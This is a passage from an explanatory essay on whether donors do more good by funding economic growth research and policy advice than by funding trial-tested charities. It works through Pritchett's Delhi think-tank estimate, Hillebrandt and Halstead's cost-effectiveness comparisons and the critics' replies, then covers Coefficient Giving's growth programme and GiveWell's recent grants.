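The 20 largest growth accelerations were worth about $30 trillion in total, and the 20 largest decelerations cost about $35 trillion, so advice that prevents a collapse could be as valuable as advice that starts a boom. Hillebrandt and Halstead also cautioned that the later gains from an acceleration go to people who are already less poor, for whom an extra dollar does less good.

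### How small a chance would be enough?

Pritchett treats the expected benefit of research as the product of three quantities: the chance that it produces reliable knowledge, the chance that this knowledge changes what governments do, and the gain if it does. If the gain is in the trillions, the expected benefit can be large even when both chances are very small.

Hillebrandt and Halstead argued that to beat the graduation approach, spending on economics must produce an expected benefit of at least 1.6 times its cost. They estimated that the world's economists had cost $6 billion a year, or $300 billion between 1960 and 2010, so the profession needed to produce $480 billion in expected benefits. China's growth was worth $14 trillion, so raising the chance of China's reforms by 3.4 percentage points would have been enough, even if economists had achieved nothing else in those 50 years. Hillebrandt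 and Halstead rounded this up to 4 points and thought economists' true influence was probably larger, since Chinese officials had consulted foreign economists widely after Mao's death in 1976.

They applied the same test less carefully to two institutions. The World Bank spent about $50 million on development economics in 2016, so it needed $80 million in benefits, which is 0.0032 per cent of the value of India's acceleration in 2002. But this compares one year's spending with a gain that decades of research may have helped to produce. If the Bank had spent the same amount every year for 20 years, the required chance would be 0.064 per cent, which is still tiny.

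Hillebrandt and Halstead made a mistake in their other example, the International Monetary Fund (IMF). At $1.2 billion a year, the IMF would cost $60 billion over 50 years. They wrote that it would beat the graduation approach if it had a 7 per cent chance of averting a single $1 trillion crisis. A 7 per cent chance is worth $70 billion, which covers the IMF's cost, but their test requires 1.6 times the cost, or $96 billion, so the correct figure is 9.6 per cent.

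Pritchett used historical evidence to argue that such chances are not negligible. China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia each changed policy after their leaders had considered economic evidence, and growth then accelerated. He accepted that economists had also given advice that seemed to fail, especially in Latin America and parts of the former Soviet bloc, but argued that advice can fail most of the time and still be worth having. If economists advised ten very poor countries, and nothing changed in nine of them while the tenth grew two percentage points faster for 20 years, the average poverty rate across the ten would fall from 72.2 to 68.6 per cent on his figures. That is the same improvement as if all ten had become unusually good at reducing poverty without extra growth. The example assumes that failed advice does no harm.

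### The think tank in Delhi

The best-known calculation in the post concerns a gift from a single foundation and comes from Pritchett's 2017 essay for the Center for Global Development, *The Perils of Partial Attribution*. In 1982, the Ford Foundation provided initial funding for the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a Delhi think tank founded the year before. According to Pritchett, ICRIER helped prepare the way for the reforms that India began after an economic crisis in 1991. He valued the resulting growth at $3.6 trillion, the sum of the gains from the country's two growth accelerations.

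Pritchett supposed that the foundation had given $36 million. He admitted that he had no idea what the real amount was, though he thought it was of that order, and he picked a number that would divide neatly. He then supposed that the money raised the chance of an effective think tank by 50 percentage points, and that such a think tank raised the chance of reform by 10 points. The expected benefit is

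0.5 × 0.1 × $3.6 trillion = $180 billion,

or $5,000 for every dollar given. He also worked out a pessimistic case, in which another donor would probably have paid anyway and the think tank had little influence:

0.1 × 0.01 × $3.6 trillion = $3.6 billion,

or $100 for every dollar.

For comparison, Pritchett imagined that the foundation had spent the $36 million on educating girls and earned a 20 per cent return, or $7.2 million, which he considered extremely optimistic. If he meant a single payment, the comparison is unfair to education, which raises earnings for years. But even $7.2 million every year forever would be worth only $144 million at a 5 per cent discount rate, a twenty-fifth of his pessimistic figure for ICRIER.

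The essay also suggests why donors might still choose the schools. A foundation can name the girls it helped and run a trial to prove that it helped them, but it can never prove that it caused India's growth. Pritchett thinks the demand for proof pushes donors towards projects they can take credit for and away from those that would do the most good.

Pritchett has since repeated the argument with more cautious numbers in *Economic growth, to a non-development economist friend*. He puts India's gain at about $2 trillion and supposes that the think tank raised the chance of it by just 1 per cent, which would still be worth $20 billion. He compares growth research to a cheap lottery ticket with a very large prize. In his view, 80 per cent of development work should go to national development, and 80 per cent of that to growth that includes the poor. He estimates that trials make spending on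 targeted programmes at most 2 per cent more effective.

### The cautious case

Hillebrandt and Halstead put Pritchett's optimistic case into a spreadsheet, using $3.572 trillion for India's gain. They calculated that the grant returns $4,961 per dollar, compared with $1.70 for the graduation approach, which makes growth 2,918 times as cost-effective.

They then changed the assumptions to favour the randomistas. They used Pritchett's pessimistic chances and replaced India with Vietnam, which they took as the median growth episode in his data, at $6,914 a head. They also replaced the graduation approach with Malaria Consortium, a GiveWell top charity that gives children medicine to prevent malaria. GiveWell had rated it 15.8 times as cost-effective as handing out cash, and Founders Pledge, which advises donors, had rated one charity's graduation programme 5 times as cost-effective as cash.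 Hillebrandt and Halstead therefore treated Malaria Consortium as about three times as good as the graduation approach, with a return of $5.40 per dollar. The spreadsheet lists this as an increase in GDP, but the charity mainly saves children's lives, so the $5.40 is better understood as a value placed on its work than as extra income.

*Growth and the case against randomistas*, a draft by Halstead and Hillebrandt, presents the results in a table. The only population listed is Ethiopia's, 102.4 million, which could mislead a reader who checks the sums. Multiplying it by Vietnam's figure of $6,914 per person gives $708 billion, but the table has $455 billion. The smaller total is right for Vietnam, since it implies about 66 million people, close to the country's population in 1989. Ethiopia's population is used only to express the programmes' benefits per person and does not affect the comparison.

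| | Optimistic, India | Pessimistic, India | Cautious, Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of an effective think tank | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Added chance of reform | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Value of the growth | $3.6 trillion | $3.6 trillion | $455 billion |
| Expected benefit | $180 billion | $3.6 billion | $455 million |
| Return per dollar on a $36 million grant | about $5,000 | about $100 | about $13 |
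| Alternative, with its return per dollar | Graduation approach, $1.70 | Graduation approach, $1.70 | Malaria Consortium, $5.40 |
| Advantage of growth | about 2,900 times | about 59 times | about 2.4 times |

In the cautious case, growth is still 2.4 times as effective, but Hillebrandt and Halstead considered that gap small enough to describe the two options as similarly effective. Most of the fall from 2,900 to 2.4 comes from lowering the assumed chances, which also have the least evidence behind them. Lowering the combined chance from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent divides the advantage by 50, using Vietnam instead of India divides it by about 8, and choosing a better charity for comparison divides it by about 3.

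Even the cautious case assumes that there was a growth acceleration a grant could have influenced. If we accept that and the other figures, a $36 million grant would need to raise the chance of Vietnam's reforms by only about one in 2,350 to match Malaria Consortium.

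## Does the growth argument survive its critics, and what have donors done?

Critics of Hillebrandt and Halstead mostly accept that growth has done enormous good, but they doubt that a donor can increase it. Their objections badly weaken the estimate that growth grants are thousands of times better than proven programmes, but not the more modest claim that growth deserves serious research. Donors have acted roughly as if they agreed. The largest funder associated with effective altruism has promised at least $40 million for growth and $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, each over three years.

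### Does anyone know how to cause growth?

Banerjee and Duflo argued in *How Poverty Ends* (2020) that economists still don't understand what makes growth last, so governments would do better to remove obvious waste and improve poor people's lives directly. Chris Blattman has raised the same objection. Pritchett concedes part of it. In a passage that Hillebrandt and Halstead quote, he writes that no one can "reliably and rigorously demonstrate exactly which actions best promote development".

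Pritchett points instead to the reforms in China, India and Vietnam, but these cases don't show which policies would produce growth elsewhere. Economists still disagree about what caused the growth, and Hillebrandt and Halstead, in their own list of promising policies, credit China with both market reforms and state protection of industry.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, an economist who has worked at the World Bank and published both trials and other studies, wrote that economists know a lot about basically sound management of a national economy but very little beyond that. Sri Lanka shows how much the basics can matter. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, Latham-Proença and Kim (2024), in *Economic Growth in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, report that its output fell by 9.5 per cent over 2022 and 2023 while poverty doubled to more than 25 per cent. A former government had made the crisis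 worse, partly by banning imports of synthetic fertilizer. An adviser could have opposed that ban without a complete theory of growth. Economists' limited knowledge is therefore a stronger objection to plans to start a boom than to efforts to prevent a disaster.

### What the next grant would achieve

The same commenter called the story of the Delhi think tank simply wrong. In his pessimistic case, Pritchett gave the Ford Foundation's grant a one in 1,000 chance of bringing about India's reforms. The commenter thought one in a million was more plausible, and added that a truly pessimistic estimate would be negative. At one in a million, the expected benefit of the $36 million grant is $3.6 million, or 10 cents per dollar.

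Both numbers are guesses. The grant has a higher expected return than the graduation approach, which returns $1.70 per dollar, if its chance of success was better than about one in 59,000. That is a very low probability, but nobody has a method for telling whether a think tank's chance of success exceeds it.

Pritchett also chose India after its growth had become famous. A donor in 1982 could not have known which country would take off. Suppose the donor had given $36 million to think tanks in each of 20 countries, and only India offered any chance of a boom. On Pritchett's pessimistic figures, the Indian grant returns $100 per dollar, but the 20 grants together return $5 per dollar, slightly less than Hillebrandt and Halstead's figure for Malaria Consortium. Their switch from India to Vietnam doesn't solve this problem, because Vietnam is the median among growth episodes that happened, a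 sample that still excludes the failures.

Halstead and the commenter found that they agreed that trials should make up only 1 to 5 per cent of work in economics, that effective altruists should study policy, and that economists do more good than harm. But Halstead expected another three person-years of work to uncover grants far better than GiveWell's top charities. The commenter expected it not to, but still wanted someone to look because the uncertainty was so great.

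### When politics is the obstacle

Even if economists know what a country should do, its rulers may not want to do it. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and colleagues, who argued for a growth programme, conceded that politics and institutions are more likely than ignorance to hold back good policy, and that paying for advice will not work in general.

They think it can work in some circumstances, such as when a crisis has opened the way to reform or a government already trusts an adviser. But a government eager for advice might have found it anyway. They answer that the market for advice works badly, because advisers are often lenders or trading partners with their own interests, and poor governments can seldom afford independent ones.

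A donor can also try to change what rulers want. Stefan Dercon, a former chief economist of Britain's aid ministry, wrote a report for the three researchers' employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, on the theory that elites will support growth if living off corruption becomes harder. One way to make it harder is to trace stolen money. The Sentry, an investigative group, spent three years on South Sudan and found that officials had diverted almost $1 billion in loans meant for food, fuel and medicine. Several more steps would be needed for such a finding to lead to faster growth.

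### Advice that does harm

A programme that fails in a trial may harm a few villages, while a bad national policy can impoverish millions. Another reader of the 2020 post objected that its spreadsheet counted the possible gains from advice but not the possible losses.

The omission matters most in the cautious case, where a grant has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing growth worth $455 billion. If the grant also had a 0.06 per cent chance of causing an equally large loss, its expected return would fall from about $13 to about $5 per dollar, and Malaria Consortium would do slightly better. Growth advocates can reduce the risk by promoting only advice that nearly all economists accept, but that is also the advice a government is most likely to have heard already.

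Foreign donors have no mandate to shape a country's laws either, which was one of Deaton's complaints about aid. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and colleagues reply that reforms last only under local leadership, and that outsiders should join debates local people already lead. This reply is more convincing for Open Philanthropy's work in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where it has paid for an adviser whom the elected government is free to ignore, than for its work in Sri Lanka. There it has paid ODI, a London research institute, to support public advocacy for reform, though ODI drew up its proposals with Sri Lankan experts.

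### Output and welfare

Hillebrandt and Halstead's ratios count dollars of output, regardless of who receives them. Open Philanthropy assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of income. Under that assumption, a 10 per cent rise does the same good at any income, and an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone on $500 a year as to someone on $5,000.

In the earlier example of a country with an income per head of $1,000, a 20-year acceleration was worth about $5,040 a head. If we weight each year's gain by the logarithm of income, the acceleration does as much good as about $3,220 given in small amounts to people on $1,000. The same proportional cut would lower growth's advantage in the cautious case from 2.4 to about 1.5. If most of the gains went to the rich, the cut would be much larger.

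Comparing income with lives is harder. GiveWell's leading charities do most of their good by preventing children's deaths, and GiveWell (2026) estimates that the money it directed in its latest reporting year will save 86,000 lives. Economists can measure how much growth lowers mortality, but to rank these charities against growth, a donor also has to decide how much extra income is as valuable as saving a child's life.

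### A trial of a local economy

The World Bank veteran on the forum also argued that trials can help inform economic policy. A government could subsidize foreign investment in some regions and not others, or try road charges in a few places. Such trials would miss effects that reach the whole country, but they could still be very informative.

The best example of a trial on this scale comes from western Kenya. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied what happened when the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. The researchers chose at random which of 653 villages got the money, and they varied the share of villages that received it, with two-thirds in some areas and one-third in others. At their peak, the transfers amounted to more than 15 per cent of the local economy.

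The researchers compared areas that received more and less cash to measure its effect on households that got none. Those households spent about 13 per cent more, because recipients bought goods and services from their neighbours. Prices barely rose. Each dollar given away increased local output by about $2.50 (the multiplier). GiveWell later raised its estimate of GiveDirectly's cost-effectiveness to three or four times the old figure, partly because of these gains to neighbours.

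So trials can measure some of the economy-wide effects that critics expected them to miss. But this trial doesn't close the gap with growth policy, because it tested a single injection of money from abroad. That raised output for a time, whereas a growth acceleration raises it further every year.

In a follow-up, *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (2025), Walker, Shankar and colleagues collected records of more than 100,000 births in the area and found that the transfers had cut deaths before the age of one by 48 per cent and before the age of five by 45 per cent. The effect was largest when the money arrived around the time of a birth and the family lived near a hospital or clinic with doctors. Extra income can therefore prevent deaths among very poor people, so an estimate that counts only dollars will undervalue it. This helps the case for growth, but it helps the case for cash more, since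 growth may not reach such families when they most need it.

### The first search for grants

Hillebrandt and Halstead had predicted that about four person-years of research would find better grants. Founders Pledge, where Halstead worked, began the research and produced an interim report in 2020 that recommended no organization.

The forum commenter, whom Founders Pledge had consulted as an expert, found this discouraging because, by the commenter's count, people had already spent at least one person-year on the question. Halstead replied that the team had stopped because it couldn't be sure of raising enough money for growth programs to justify its own time and that of the organizations it would evaluate, not because it lacked promising options. The prediction therefore remained largely untested.

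### Open Philanthropy's growth programme

Open Philanthropy, a much richer donor, took up the search. According to GiveWell, it began as a project there. It gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and colleagues write that the foundation at first doubted it could speed up growth. Over two years, its staff interviewed more than 50 experts, commissioned reports and made two exploratory grants. In October 2024 it announced a growth programme that would spend at least $30 million over three years. The announcement thanks Pritchett for advice but doesn't mention Hillebrandt and Halstead, and there is no sign that their post led to the programme.

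The three researchers accepted that growth is a crowded field, in which governments and international banks have spent many hundreds of billions of dollars. They thought a private foundation could still be useful because it can take more risks and move faster. The average World Bank project was worth $89.6 million and took 19 months to approve, while most of Open Philanthropy's grants are between $50,000 and $5 million and typically take about a month.

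The first exploratory grant, in 2023, provided $500,000 for Arvind Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to India's government, to take leave from his university and advise Tamil Nadu, a state of 76 million people. The state has since adopted two energy market reforms that his team suggested, separating power generation from distribution and thermal power from renewables. The team also helped redesign a tax on property transfers. A further grant of $680,000 supported more of Subramanian's work with Indian states (Open Philanthropy, *Peterson Institute for International Economics Indian Economic Policy Reform*, 2024), and the team expanded into Punjab.

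Such a grant needs only a small chance of success to look worthwhile. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered its standard for health and development grants, so that each dollar must now do as much good as giving about $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, raising anyone's income by 1 per cent for a year counts as $500 on this scale, and doing so for everyone in Tamil Nadu counts as $38 billion. The $500,000 grant must produce $500 million on this scale, which it would do on average if it had a 1.3 per cent chance of raising the state's incomes by 1 per cent for one year.

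It is much harder to find out whether the grant had that chance. Open Philanthropy expects the energy reforms to lower prices and attract investment, but Tamil Nadu could adopt them without growing faster, and it might have adopted them without the grant. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and colleagues admit that the foundation may never know whether its grantees contributed to growth. They plan to track signs of progress, such as new laws and meetings with officials, but warn that these can mislead.

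The other exploratory grant has produced fewer clear results. ODI used it to publish essays containing 27 policy proposals for Sri Lanka and to hold public events about them. The country's economy stabilized in 2024, but the three researchers credit its own policies, an IMF programme and Indian aid.

By May 2025 the budget had grown to at least $40 million over three years, in partnership with another donor, the Livelihood Impact Fund. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing the New Leader of Our Economic Growth in LMICs Program* (2025), the programme's head is Justin Sandefur, an economist who had spent more than 15 years at the Center for Global Development. Sandefur and Subramanian had studied the African Growth and Opportunity Act, an American law that lets many African goods in duty-free. They estimated that it raised eligible countries' clothing exports by 1.3 per cent of their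 GDP a year from 2001 to 2005. One of the programme's early ideas was to advocate for renewing the law, which would mean trying to influence politics in Washington, as Deaton had told students to do.

The programme, now called the Global Growth Fund, has little to report so far. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) describes grantees' achievements in many other fields, but on growth it mentions only that the fund has started making grants for research, policy advice and businesses with a social mission, and will make them faster in 2026. It names no growth grant or result. In September, Coefficient Giving's *Introducing the New Leader of Our Work on Global Health and Development* (2026) announced that Amanda Glassman, previously at the Inter-American Development Bank, would oversee the fund. Cheney's *As aid shrinks, top philanthropies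 test new ways to spur economic growth* (2025) reported that the Gates Foundation is also trying out ways to help poor countries grow.

### Where most of the money went

Growth remains a small part of what these donors do. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025. The growth programme's minimum budget works out at about $13 million a year, or just over 1 per cent of that total.

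GiveWell has expanded quickly. Its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025, and by the middle of 2026 GiveWell had already committed more than $400 million for that year. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its planned 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell also lowered its standard from eight times the value of its benchmark to six. On 30 November, Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) announced a further $3.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria.

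These sums show where donors think they can spend large amounts well, but are a poorer guide to how much they value the best growth grant. An adviser in Tamil Nadu costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and a government needs only a limited number of them, whereas a single net campaign in four Nigerian states cost $62.6 million this year.

GiveWell has also moved some way from the approach that Hillebrandt and Halstead criticized. GiveWell (2026) reported that $309 million of its 2025 grants, nearly three-quarters of the total, went to programmes other than its top charities. Most of its money still goes to health, but its researchers now study questions such as why clinics run out of essential medicines.

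In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched a $165 million fund to pay for advice to governments in poor countries on which health programmes to keep as foreign aid falls (Coefficient Giving 2026). The Livelihood Impact Fund, Coefficient Giving's partner on growth, is also a backer. The new fund plans to recommend at least $130 million in grants over three years, more than three times the minimum for growth grants.
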